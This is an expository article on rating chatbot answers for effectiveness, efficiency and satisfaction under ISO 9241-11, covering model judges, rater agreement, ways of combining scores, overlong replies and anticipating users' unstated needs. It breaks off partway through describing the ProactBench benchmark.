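# Rating language-model answers for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and the problem of overlong replies

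## What usability means, and how answers came to be rated

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, and people can ask it questions through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. To find out which answers are good, developers and researchers collect ratings from people or, now often, from other language models. Many of these ratings concern correctness. Ergonomics, the study of how people and the things they use work together, uses a broader measure called usability, which covers whether people reach their goal, how much time and effort that takes, and how they feel about it.

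Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. A short reply might be "Six minutes in boiling water, then cold water to stop the cooking." A long reply gives the same six minutes in its fourth paragraph, after a remark on the popularity of soft-boiled eggs, a list of equipment and a note on freshness. It ends with advice on peeling, storage and high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature and eggs take longer. The short reply is better for a cook standing over a boiling pan, but a cook in a mountain town who did not think to mention the altitude will get a runny egg from it and needs the altitude advice in the long one. Checking the facts cannot settle which reply is better, because both are correct. They differ in how much reading they require and how much of a particular cook's need they meet.

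### The ISO definition

The usual definition of usability comes from Part 11 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) generally known as ISO 9241-11. Under its definition, a system, product or service is usable to the extent that specified users can reach specified goals with it effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a specified context of use. The context of use is the combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. ISO reviewed this edition in 2023 and kept it in force, and researchers still start from its definition. For example, *Exploring Usability and Legal Practice* (2026) applies it to the digital forensics that German courts and prosecutors rely on.

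Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. So an accurate reply can still be ineffective if it leaves the mountain cook with a poor result.

Efficiency is the resources used in relation to the results achieved. ISO lists time, human effort, money and materials as resources. For a chatbot's answer, the main ones are usually reading time and the effort of finding the useful part, though a failed attempt to follow the answer can also waste materials.

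Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations. Because satisfaction depends on expectations, the same page of text can please someone who wanted a lesson in cooking eggs and irritate someone who wanted only a number.

These definitions are broader than the ones they replaced. The first edition of the standard, part of ISO's *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), covered only products and dealt mainly with office work at screens. The 2018 edition added systems and services, and included personal and organisational goals. Satisfaction, which had meant freedom from discomfort and a positive attitude to the product, now covers a wider range of responses.

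The change to efficiency matters most for judging answers. In 1998 ISO related resources to accuracy and completeness, and suggested dividing effectiveness by time, effort or cost. This works well for its example of printing copies of a report, where the output is a number of usable copies per hour, but badly for a single question. Suppose a cook reads the short reply in 5 seconds and the long one in 60, and both lead to a perfect soft-boiled egg. Dividing 1 by the seconds gives 0.2 for the short reply and about 0.017 for the long one. But a reply that gets the cook halfway in 2 seconds scores 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25, which is higher than either, even though the egg isn't properly cooked. The 2018 definition relates resources to results without giving a formula.

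Both editions treat usability as something that happens when people use a product. In the 2018 text, ISO states that usability is "not an attribute of a product", although a product's attributes can contribute to it. *What is Usability?* (2015) notes that "specified" occurs three times in the definition, and quotes Brooke, who devised a widely used usability questionnaire, as saying that usability exists only with reference to particular contexts. On this view, nobody can say whether the long reply is usable without knowing who is reading it and what for.

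Someone who rates a single answer has normally not acted on it. Their usability score is a forecast of what would happen if the intended user did, and it can be wrong even when the rater has read the answer carefully. The 1998 edition of the ISO standard allows users' own perceptions as an indication of effectiveness and efficiency where objective measures are unavailable, but the perceptions of a stranger or a language model are further removed from actual use.

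ISO did not supply a scale or a test either. The 2018 edition describes no specific method of evaluation, and its annex on measurement is for information only. The 1998 edition recommends at least one measure for each of the three criteria, but states that there is no general rule for choosing or combining them because their relative importance depends on the context. It also advises measuring a general-purpose product in several representative contexts. This advice applies to chatbots, which are more general than most products. Researchers who score answers from 1 to 5 for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction take only the three criteria from ISO and design the rest themselves.

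### Chatbots before large language models

Researchers applied the criteria of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction to chatbots well before ChatGPT. Radziwill and Benton (2017), in *Evaluating Quality of Chatbots and Intelligent Conversational Agents*, searched publications from 1990 to 2017 and narrowed more than 7,000 hits to a few dozen papers and ten trade articles. They listed every chatbot quality described as desirable in these sources and grouped similar ones. After two or three rounds of grouping, they noticed that the groups roughly matched ISO's criteria.

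Radziwill and Benton's chatbot criteria only loosely match ISO's three parts of usability. Under effectiveness they list accurate interpretation of commands, correct language, breadth of knowledge and the ability to hold a themed discussion. Under satisfaction they list greetings, warmth, the ability to "make tasks more fun", privacy and honesty. Under efficiency they list robustness to unexpected or manipulative input, avoiding inappropriate remarks, and handing the user over to a human when necessary. Most of these are properties of the chatbot, which ISO distinguishes from usability. Radziwill and Benton describe efficiency as how well resources are applied to reach the goal, which makes it easy to overlook the user's time and effort. None of their efficiency items concerns the user's time, so a chatbot could meet them all even if users had to read through five paragraphs to find each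 answer.

They also tried to combine the attributes into a single score. Their method, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, has people compare attributes two at a time and state how much more one matters than the other, then calculates weights from these comparisons. In their worked example, a new version of a chatbot measures better than the old one on six of nine attributes, the same on one and slightly worse on two. Yet the old version wins the weighted total by 66.2% to 33.8%. One reason is that accessibility, where the new version did slightly worse, has more than half the weight. Another is that, apparently by mistake, the version that measured worse gets the larger share of points on two attributes, coping with unexpected input and passing users to a human. Swapping those shares puts the new version ahead by about 51% to 49%. Separate scores would have made both the weighting and the mistake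 easy to spot. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a paper on AI assistance for fashion shoppers, keeps its measures separate for a different reason, which is that speed, comfort and quality of results may move in different directions.

Some of the older methods Radziwill and Benton reviewed look similar to current ones. One researcher rated six commercial Polish chatbots on ten attributes, each from 1 to 5. Another recommended PARADISE, a framework that weighs satisfaction and task success against costs.

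Experiments with real users came closer to what ISO meant. Ren, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling*, tabulated the usability measures in 25 controlled experiments on chatbots. All 25 measured satisfaction, 18 efficiency and only 11 effectiveness. Here efficiency did include the user's time, since 13 of the experiments recorded how long a task took.

| Criterion | Components in the 2018 standard | Typical measures in the chatbot experiments | Experiments, of 25 |
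|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Accuracy, completeness | Task completion, number of errors, accuracy | 11 |
| Efficiency | Time, human effort, money, materials | Completion time, communication effort, mental effort, quality of response | 18 |
| Satisfaction | Physical, cognitive and emotional responses | Ease of use, pleasure, learnability, wish to use the chatbot again | 25 |

Ren and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, in 2019, with 132 students in 44 teams. Each team drew one diagram of a program's parts with SOCIO, a chatbot that takes typed instructions such as "add class X", and another with Creately, a drag-and-drop web tool. The results differed across measures, so no single measure could have replaced the others. With SOCIO, the teams finished about a minute sooner, out of a maximum of 30, and sent each other about seven fewer messages. Completeness was practically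 the same with both tools. Satisfaction was about 6 points higher with SOCIO on a 100-point scale, but the evidence for this difference was weaker, and in one of the three experiments satisfaction was higher with Creately.

The same experiments show a trade-off that recurs with long and short answers. Ren and colleagues compared each diagram with an ideal one drawn by experts. Precision is the share of a team's elements that belong in the ideal diagram, and recall is the share of the ideal diagram that the team included. In the first experiment, SOCIO teams averaged 0.77 for precision and 0.57 for recall, while Creately teams averaged 0.66 and 0.71. SOCIO's diagrams therefore left out more of the ideal diagram but contained less that did not belong. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is high only when both are high. Applied to these averages,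 it gives about 0.66 for SOCIO and 0.68 for Creately, which are nearly equal even though the diagrams had different faults.

### From users to raters

Experiments of this kind are slow and require a finished system, so most research on language models has judged the text instead. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues for bringing ISO's definition into the field. It distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which looks at properties of a text such as fluency, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures the effect of the finished system in use. For a model that drafts email replies, for example, how much people like the drafts may not indicate how much time the drafts save. The paper also reports that, among 20 years of computational linguistics papers with "human" and "eval" in the title, fewer than 7% mentioned user experience in the title or abstract.

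People began rating ordinary chatbot answers in large numbers because existing tests did not reflect their preferences. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, observed that people strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but that on standard tests with short, checkable answers, these models scored about the same as predecessors without that training. To measure preferences directly, they wrote 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and opened a website, Chatbot Arena, where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in a month. Because human votes were slow and expensive to collect, they also had GPT-4, then a leading model, judge the answers. Its choices agreed with people's over 80% of the time, about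 as often as people agreed with each other.

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare answers. It can rate a single answer by giving it a score, or make a pairwise comparison by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. Comparisons pick up small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for 6 chatbots to 190 for 20. They also show only which answer won, even when both are overlong. Ratings avoid both problems, but Zheng and colleagues warned that ratings may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

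Ratings depend heavily on the criteria the judge is given. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, has a sample instruction that combines "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity" into one score from 1 to 10. Its sample for pairwise comparison lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Neither includes the reader's time, and the depth criterion gives a judge a justification for choosing a longer reply.

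The most common alternative to a 10-point score is a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), often with a rubric describing what earns each score. Researchers sometimes use different scales for the same quality. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) traced how researchers rated the fluency of one well-known set of summaries. The original human raters used a scale from 1 to 5, but later researchers had models score fluency from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none.

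Researchers usually check a model judge by comparing its scores with people's. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. A judge that gives every answer one point more than people do correlates perfectly with them, so correlation alone cannot show that the scores match.

Simple agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, can be high by chance. Two raters who each call 90% of answers acceptable at random, without reading them, will agree about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. These two raters get a kappa of 0. If raters agree on 80% of cases where chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction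 to any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For yes-or-no labels, such as whether an answer is too long, researchers often report the F1 score, using people's labels as the reference.

Reliability is how far ratings repeat when the same answer is rated again or by another rater. Human ratings are not especially reliable. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again after a short interval. Validity is how far ratings measure what they are said to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues tie reliability to random error and validity to systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction every time. A judge that only counted words would give the same scores every time without measuring usability.

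*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that, for model judges, reliability and validity do not limit each other, so a reliable judge need not be valid. It also casts doubt on the standard check against human labels. Judges designed to be insensitive to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections, so a judge can agree with people more than half the time while measuring something else.

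## Turning the three criteria into a score for one answer

Usability is easiest to score when researchers can watch people use a product. *An online network tool for quality information to answer questions* is a 2010 study of a website on safety and health at work. Observers counted a task as effective if the participant completed it. They graded efficiency on four levels, from "efficient" (no problems or detours) to "inefficient" (task not completed). Participants then reported whether they were satisfied, dissatisfied or neither.

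Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually has only the question and the reply, so the rating's designer must decide who the user is, what the user is trying to do and what counts against efficiency. The designer must also choose the raters, the number of points on the scale and what each point means.

### The user, the goal and the cost

Suppose someone asks how to remove black mould from the grout between bathroom tiles. The rater can't tell from the question how much the user knows about bleach or what else they clean the tiles with, and has to guess. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) has raters imagine that they are the user, while a prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has a model predict the user's satisfaction without a profile of them. In both cases, the rater may assume the user knows what the rater knows, and so overlook that the answer leaves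 out something a beginner needs.

The goal can be narrow or broad. Instructions for using bleach are enough if the goal is clean grout, but if it is clean grout without injury, the reply must also warn that bleach releases toxic chlorine gas when mixed with vinegar or other acids. Published definitions differ on whether such a warning counts toward effectiveness. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, includes "lack of negative consequences" in effectiveness, alongside accuracy and completeness. The 2018 ISO standard puts "Avoidance of harm from use" in an annex on how usability relates to other concepts, according to the table of contents published by DIN, the German standards body. A rubric for practical advice should state whether these warnings count toward effectiveness, since two careful raters could otherwise give the same reply a 5 and a 2.

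Similarly, if a rubric doesn't assign padding to one criterion, a rater may subtract points for the same superfluous paragraph under both efficiency and effectiveness. Reading time belongs to efficiency, but padding can also cause mistakes. *Effect of Prior Health Knowledge on the Usability*, a 2020 study of two home medical devices, lists unnecessary output that interferes with the user's task as a sign of low effectiveness. One workable division is to count the time that padding takes under efficiency, and to lower effectiveness only if the padding is likely to make the user miss or misunderstand something.

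Different raters notice different faults. The person who asked about a mouldy bathroom knows the goal best but may not notice a missing warning. A chemist will notice it, but may find a technical reply clear when the person who asked would not.

### The scale and the wording of each score

A five-point scale seems reasonable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) had model judges rate chatbot replies on scales of three, five and seven points. For qualities that come in degrees, such as coherence, ratings were modestly more reliable with five points than with three. Seven points brought no consistent further gain and sometimes made the ratings less reliable. People also seem to want more than a yes-or-no choice. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave five participants a yes-or-no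 form, and two complained that it was too coarse. Another five used a five-point scale and mostly approved of it.

Numerical scores are ambiguous without descriptions. Mangold and Hoffmann (2025), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, give the example of a 50% score for incorrect facts, which could mean that only parts of a statement are true or that the general claim is right but the details are wrong. They therefore described scores 1, 3 and 5 in words for each quality in their questionnaire.

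The middle of the scale needs the most careful wording. Elangovan and colleagues report that people repeat their own ratings more consistently when an item is very good or very bad than when it falls in between. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* addresses this by defining a 3 as a reply that partly meets the need but leaves the user more dissatisfied than satisfied, and a 4 as one that basically meets the need with only slight faults. A score of 1 covers replies that are seriously irrelevant, unusable or misleading, or that leave out a key constraint. A rater who considers the bleach warning a key constraint would have to give a reply without it a 1, however neat the rest is.

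A scale whose numbers run opposite to its name can also cause errors. In one test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model had to rate verbosity from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning "very concise". It gave high scores to wordy answers and low scores to concise ones, apparently because it took a high score to mean high verbosity. Calling the scale "conciseness" would have avoided this. Another prompt in the same paper tells the judge to lower a score of 2 to 1 if the user would have to ask a follow-up question to get missing practical details. This keeps the judge from treating a reply as the right length merely because it is short.

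Raters find it hard to agree on brevity, even when the criterion is clearly worded. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people helped to rate 24 explanations of software failures on four criteria, and their unanimity was lowest for brevity, at 0.0.

### What is lost when nobody uses the answer

A rater who imagines the user's outcome tends to confuse how good a reply seems with how well it works. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level computer menu, although they were much faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. They also warn of a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. Because fluent text is easy to process, people are more likely to consider it true and complete.

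Onlookers are also not good at judging what would satisfy a user. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". They agreed only 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. They were comparing whole conversations, not scoring single answers, so agreement on single answers could be higher or lower. Still, if two onlookers agree this rarely, at least one of them must often be wrong.

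Some failures only appear when someone acts on a reply. A rater has to read all of a 400-word reply, so they find the bleach warning in the sixth paragraph and give full marks for completeness. The person with the mouldy bathroom may stop reading after the second paragraph and start spraying without having seen the warning, which makes the long reply no safer for them than one that left it out.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into individual facts and checking whether each is present, instead of asking how complete the text seems. For the mould question, a rater could check for five items: dilute the bleach, leave it on, scrub, rinse, and do not mix bleach with other cleaners. This makes effectiveness easier to rate consistently. But a reply that lacks only the warning would still score 80%, so the rubric needs to mark some items as essential.

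### Three replies to one question

The way in which scores are combined can matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose the person asking about mould often cleans the same tiles with vinegar and has not mentioned it. The goal is to clean the grout without injury, and efficiency covers only the effort of reading. The three replies are:

- **Short and complete:** "Spray on diluted bleach, leave it for ten minutes, scrub and rinse. Never use it with vinegar or other cleaners, because the fumes can be toxic."
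- **Long and complete:** the same instructions and warning, with paragraphs on the biology of mould, the history of grout and the merits of different brushes.
- **Short, without the warning:** "Spray on diluted bleach, leave it for ten minutes, scrub and rinse."

The scores below are invented but plausible. The third reply gets 4 for satisfaction because a user who has just read it does not know anything is missing. The plain mean adds the scores and divides by three. The weighted mean gives effectiveness half the weight and the other two criteria a quarter each. The capped mean is the plain mean, except that if effectiveness is 2 or lower, it cannot exceed the effectiveness score.

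| Reply | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Satisfaction | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and complete | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.67 |
| Long and complete | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| Short, without the warning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.25 | 2.00 |

The short, complete reply always scores highest, but the order of the other two depends on the weights. The plain mean ranks the dangerous reply, which lacks the warning, above the long one. The weighted mean reverses this because it gives effectiveness enough weight. If effectiveness has weight *w* and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the long reply scores 5*w* + 2.5(1 − *w*) and the dangerous reply scores 2*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is 0.4, so any smaller weight puts the dangerous reply ahead. Researchers can also estimate weights from users' ratings, as in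 PARADISE, but in any weighted mean a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. With half the weight on effectiveness, a useless reply that is quick and pleasant to read (1, 5 and 5) still gets 3 out of 5.

Other simple formulas don't solve the problem. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root gives 3.11 for the long reply and 3.42 for the one without the warning, because a 2 for efficiency counts the same as a 2 for effectiveness. Using only the lowest score gives both replies a 2.

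A cap prevents brevity or charm from offsetting a serious failure. It also fits the first edition of the ISO standard. *A Method of Evaluating Effect of QoS Degradation on Multidimensional QoE* (2015) points out that this edition has evaluators state target values for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. A reply that misses the effectiveness target has failed, even if it scores well on the other two criteria.

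The drawback of a cap is that the total can jump sharply at the threshold. If a second rater gives the reply that omits the warning a 3 for effectiveness instead of a 2, its total rises from 2.00 to 4.00 and it overtakes the long reply. Limiting the total to one point above effectiveness makes the jump smaller, from 3.00 to 4.00. People's ratings are least consistent near the middle of the scale, so it helps to have several raters score any reply close to the threshold.

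How the rubric defines the goal and when the user rates satisfaction can affect the score more than the choice of formula. If the rubric defines the goal only as clean grout, the reply without the warning earns 5 for effectiveness and ties with the best reply at 4.67 under both the plain and the capped mean. If the user rates satisfaction after mixing bleach and vinegar, the rating probably drops from 4 to 1, and that reply's plain mean falls from 3.67 to 2.67, below the long reply's.

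### A large attempt with a model as judge

User Reported Scenarios, an early large attempt to score answers by how well they meet users' needs, used a cap of this kind. For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected 1,846 real cases of chatbot use from 712 people in 23 countries. The participants assigned each case to one of six intents, such as finding a fact, asking for advice or leisure. The researchers then put 1,024 of the questions to ten chatbot services and had GPT-4 score the answers.

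For each question, the judge received the user's intent, five criteria chosen for that intent and a reference answer worth 8 out of 10. It compared the new answer with the reference, scored each criterion from 1 to 10 and then gave an overall score. An answer that was irrelevant, harmful or wrong on an essential fact could get no more than 2 overall, and a harmless answer that did not meet the user's requirements could get no more than 4. To score 9 or 10, an answer had to be significantly better than the reference. Within these limits, the judge combined the criteria without a set formula.

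The intent strongly affects how the judge treats length. If the mould question counts as a request for advice, the criteria are user satisfaction, factuality, fairness and responsibility, creativity, and richness. Responsibility covers potential risks, which should help the judge notice a missing warning, but richness covers detailed explanations and examples, which favours the long reply. If the same question counts as a factual one, clarity, completeness and logical coherence replace the last three, and the definition of clarity mentions concise language. The judge was also told that longer answers are not necessarily better, but a general reminder may not outweigh a criterion that rewards detail.

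Wang and colleagues report two high correlations with people's views. The first, 0.95, compares average scores for the six intents with the satisfaction 420 people reported for each kind of use. These people rated their general experience, not the answers in the benchmark. With only six points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99. The second correlation, 0.94, is across services. The researchers ranked the services using the verdicts of five people, who compared pairs of answers to 400 questions and reached a verdict on 350.

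A correlation across ten services indicates little about single answers, because averaging removes most of the random error. Suppose the quality of one service's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Within that service, the correlation between scores and true quality is 1 ÷ √(1² + 2²), or about 0.45. But averaging over 1,024 answers divides the typical error by √1,024, or 32, leaving about 0.06 of a point. The ten services' averages ranged from 6.29 to 8.15, with a standard deviation of about 0.54, so an error of 0.06 would hardly affect their order, and the correlation across services would be about 0.99. A judge can therefore be excellent for choosing a service even if it is unreliable for rating a single answer, such as one about bleach.

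Wang and colleagues mention another limitation that matters for anticipation. Some services replied to a vague question by asking for more details. In a test with only one reply, the judge may count this as a failure, even though asking may be the best way to find out that the user has vinegar on the tiles.

### Different rating methods, different winners

The comparison by Popp and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, shows how far single answers can depart from a model's average. They had each of four models generate 20 replies to one question about a passage from their own intranet, then kept one good and one bad reply from each model. Twenty participants, five for each method, judged the eight replies for honesty and comprehensibility. The six methods were ratings from 1 to 5, yes-or-no verdicts, pairwise comparisons, choices of the best and worst in groups of four,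 spoken comments, and written comments.

Of the four models, GPT-4 came first and Mistral last with all four scoring methods. Llama came second with three of the methods, but Luminous came second in the pairwise comparisons. Each method had a different group of only five participants, so this change could be due to the people and not the method. Popp and colleagues consider the groups too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

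GPT-4 had the best average score because both of its replies were decent, but under three of the four methods the best single reply came from Luminous, the weakest of the four models on a general leaderboard at the time. Popp and colleagues also observed that more concise replies outperformed GPT-4's verbose ones. This is only one question, but the people rating its answers closely did not prefer the wordier ones.

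A participant needed about 26 minutes to rate the eight replies from 1 to 5, but 61 minutes to compare all 28 pairs. Popp and colleagues estimated that a study large enough to detect differences between the replies would cost about €69 with ratings and €2,297 with comparisons. These estimates are rough because they are based on five people per method, but the gap is large enough to make ratings attractive when there are many answers to judge.

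### Whether raters keep the criteria apart

Separate scores are useful only if raters judge each criterion separately. Three scores that all reflect one general impression contain no more information than one score, and changing their weights will hardly change the order of the answers.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that raters often confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. Three researchers judged four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. In the first two rounds they scored qualities such as relevance, correctness and depth from 1 ("Never") to 5 ("Always"), and in the second they also scored satisfaction. In the third they reported only whether they had noticed an error. Their scores also differed widely. When one chatbot planned a train journey without giving an actual timetable, the three raters scored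 its relevance 1, 3 and 5. The scale's wording may have contributed, since it is not obvious what it means for a single answer to be relevant "a few times".

The length of an answer and its number of references strongly influenced evaluators' satisfaction, even when the content was doubtful. One evaluator also complained that the chatbot had named only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although only one had been requested. Oliveira and colleagues interpret this as a sign that evaluators expected help that nobody had asked for.

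But the evaluators did not reliably distinguish useful additions from useless ones. One question asked for a plan for a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, by a traveller who could go only in mid-May. The chatbot LeChat suggested three blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that most of the trees would have finished flowering. An answer that anticipated the traveller's needs would have begun with that fact, but all three evaluators still rated the reply as relevant. The study is small, and the researchers identified these patterns from scores and comments, without varying the length of otherwise identical answers. It gives reason to suspect that length raises satisfaction, but does not establish by how much.

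Mangold and Hoffmann ran into the same problem when they used GPT-4o as a judge. Their 12-item questionnaire rates answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model. At first, other qualities influenced GPT-4o's ratings, so the researchers told it to consider only the criterion in question and made a separate request for each one. After that, its ratings followed the descriptions of the criteria more closely than people's ratings did. For example, a human rater gave lower scores for matching the topic when a reply contained false information, although the description did not mention truth.

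Two of the items help in judging length. For depth, a reply gets 5 if the amount of detail fits the question and loses points if it is too deep or too shallow, so a longer reply does not automatically score higher. For repetition, a reply gets 5 if it repeats nothing, 3 for one repetition and 1 for many. Mangold and Hoffmann added the repetition item after noticing that real answers made the same point several times and that no item in their draft covered this.

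In the test of the questionnaire, two raters scored only four answers, and one of them could see the model's ratings. Their agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.91. The reported statistics fit a comparison of 12 items rather than four answers, so the raters may have agreed on which qualities were strong without agreeing on which answer was best. The rater who saw the model's scores found them useful but only partly agreed with them.

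### Studies that use exactly the three criteria

Studies in which raters score each answer separately for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction are very hard to find. Seaborn (2025), in *ChatGPT and U(X)*, reviewed 58 studies that measured people's experience of ChatGPT and concluded that there was still no coherent way to evaluate it. *User-centric AI* uses the three ISO criteria, but to evaluate generative AI apps from app-store reviews. A review covers weeks or months of use, and often discusses things like design and price as well as the text of the answers.

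Other studies score single answers but not on all three criteria. *Reconsidering Writing Pedagogy in the Era of ChatGPT* reports a usability test in which students rated their satisfaction with five ChatGPT texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.4 to 4.4 depending on the text. Wang and colleagues write that their benchmark mainly concerns satisfaction, and they list effectiveness and efficiency among the important aspects it leaves out. But their "user satisfaction" criterion is whether a reply fully meets the user's needs, which is closer to what ISO calls effectiveness.

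An unrequested warning should raise effectiveness and slightly lower efficiency, while a paragraph on the history of grout should lower efficiency and add nothing to effectiveness. None of these studies tests that prediction by adding each kind of text to the same reply and scoring the three criteria separately.

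## Effectiveness: accuracy, completeness and needs the user did not state

Effectiveness has two parts, accuracy and completeness, and a reply can be accurate but incomplete. The short reply about bathroom mould that omits the vinegar warning is fully accurate and answers the question as worded. It is incomplete only when judged against the user's goal, which is to clean the grout without injury.

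Researchers can measure accuracy and completeness separately. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an assistant a sheet of facts and a simulated user a list of needs. A model judge then sorts the content of the replies into correct facts, distorted facts and claims the sheet does not support. Fact accuracy is the number of correct facts divided by the total number of correct and distorted facts. Coverage is the share of the user's needs that the replies address. A reply whose only fact is correct and addresses one of five needs therefore scores 100% for accuracy and 20% for coverage.

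A rater can fairly easily check whether a reply includes everything the user asked for. If someone asks for three hotels with prices, the reply should contain three hotels and three prices. To judge whether the reply includes everything the user's goal requires, the rater has to work out what else this user needs, as the model had to when it wrote the reply.

### What counts as anticipation

Anticipation means working out what the user needs but has not stated, then supplying it or asking about it. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally, using *E* for the explicit information, such as the goals and facts the user has given, and *I* for the implicit information, which is everything unstated that a complete solution also depends on. If *f* is the model, the ideal answer is *f*(*E*, *I*), but a model that works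 only from the request produces *f*(*E*). To get closer to the ideal, the model has to estimate the implicit information, which it can do by reasoning about the request or asking the user, and use that estimate, *Î*, to answer with *f*(*E*, *Î*).

The notation does not specify what belongs in *I*, which is the hardest question. Huang and colleagues include whatever is "necessary for a complete solution", but two careful people can disagree about what is necessary. The formula also has no term for the length of the answer or the number of questions.

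Anticipating a user's unstated needs differs from predicting what will come up next. *Bridging the Gap* (Meng, Tonolini and colleagues, 2025) studies software that follows a conversation and retrieves documents without being asked. One of its tasks, "interest anticipation", is to find what someone will want to explore next, such as a page on savoury oatcakes after a remark about savoury pancakes. But a correct guess about the next topic may not meet any need, and users may never raise some needs because they don't know enough to ask, such as the need for a warning that bleach reacts with vinegar.

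*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) counts a clarifying question as anticipation only if it asks about an implication the user left unstated, not about something the user has already mentioned.

Adding every possible caveat does not count either, because it requires no judgement about the particular user. Harfi and colleagues expect a suggestion to connect to a specific detail in the conversation. Their example of a generic suggestion is a model telling a traveller to check the weather forecast and consider travel insurance. A one-line question often contains no personal detail, so the reason for a suggestion has to come from the task. For example, a warning not to mix bleach with vinegar is justified because the mixture is dangerous for anyone and both are common in bathrooms.

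### Hard cases

A question can rest on a false premise, as when someone asks which platform the Eurostar leaves from at London Waterloo. It has left from St Pancras since 2007, so a reply that names a Waterloo platform is inaccurate. "It no longer leaves from Waterloo" accurately and fully answers the question as worded, but doesn't tell the user where to go. Correcting the premise makes the reply accurate, and naming St Pancras anticipates an unstated need, since the user presumably wants to catch a train. The correction should also come early, but the cherry-blossom reply left its correction to the end.

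A rater can catch some omissions by imagining the user following the advice and asking what would happen next. In one ProactBench conversation, a user who will be away for two nights with only a small motel fridge wants help deciding what to eat. The user then mentions having ripe tomatoes and wilted lettuce, and hating to waste food. The obvious reply, which explains what to eat first and how to store the rest, could leave the user with rotten tomatoes at home. Qwen3.5-397B, a model from Alibaba, pointed out that delicate produce would not last until the user's return. Advice that ignored the trip would have earned only partial credit.

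When a request is vague, asking is better than answering if the plausible readings lead to different answers and a wrong guess would be worse for the user than a short exchange. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "help me work on this text", which could mean translating it or summarising it, and no single answer serves both. For the egg question, however, most cooks live low enough for the usual time to work, so it is better to add a clause about altitude than to delay everyone with a question.

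### A rubric written before the reply

Harfi and colleagues at Boson AI published ProactBench in May 2026 to test whether models notice needs that a user has implied but not stated. It consists of 198 artificial conversations of up to ten turns, with replies scored at 624 points.

Three language models produce each conversation. The first, the planner, receives the simulated user's identity and actual goal, and selects what the user will reveal next. It releases at most one main detail per message, because revealing everything at once would make the test one of reading comprehension. The second model writes the user's messages in one of 24 styles, some terse and some chatty. The third is the assistant, which receives only the conversation.

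Before the assistant replies, the planner decides whether that reply will count and, if so, writes the rubric for it. This prevents the judge from adjusting the standard to fit an impressive reply. The researchers hide the rubric from the assistant because a model that could read it would only have to follow instructions. Also, every model they test continues from recorded conversations in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the assistant. If Gemini had known the user's hidden goal, its replies could have revealed it to those models.

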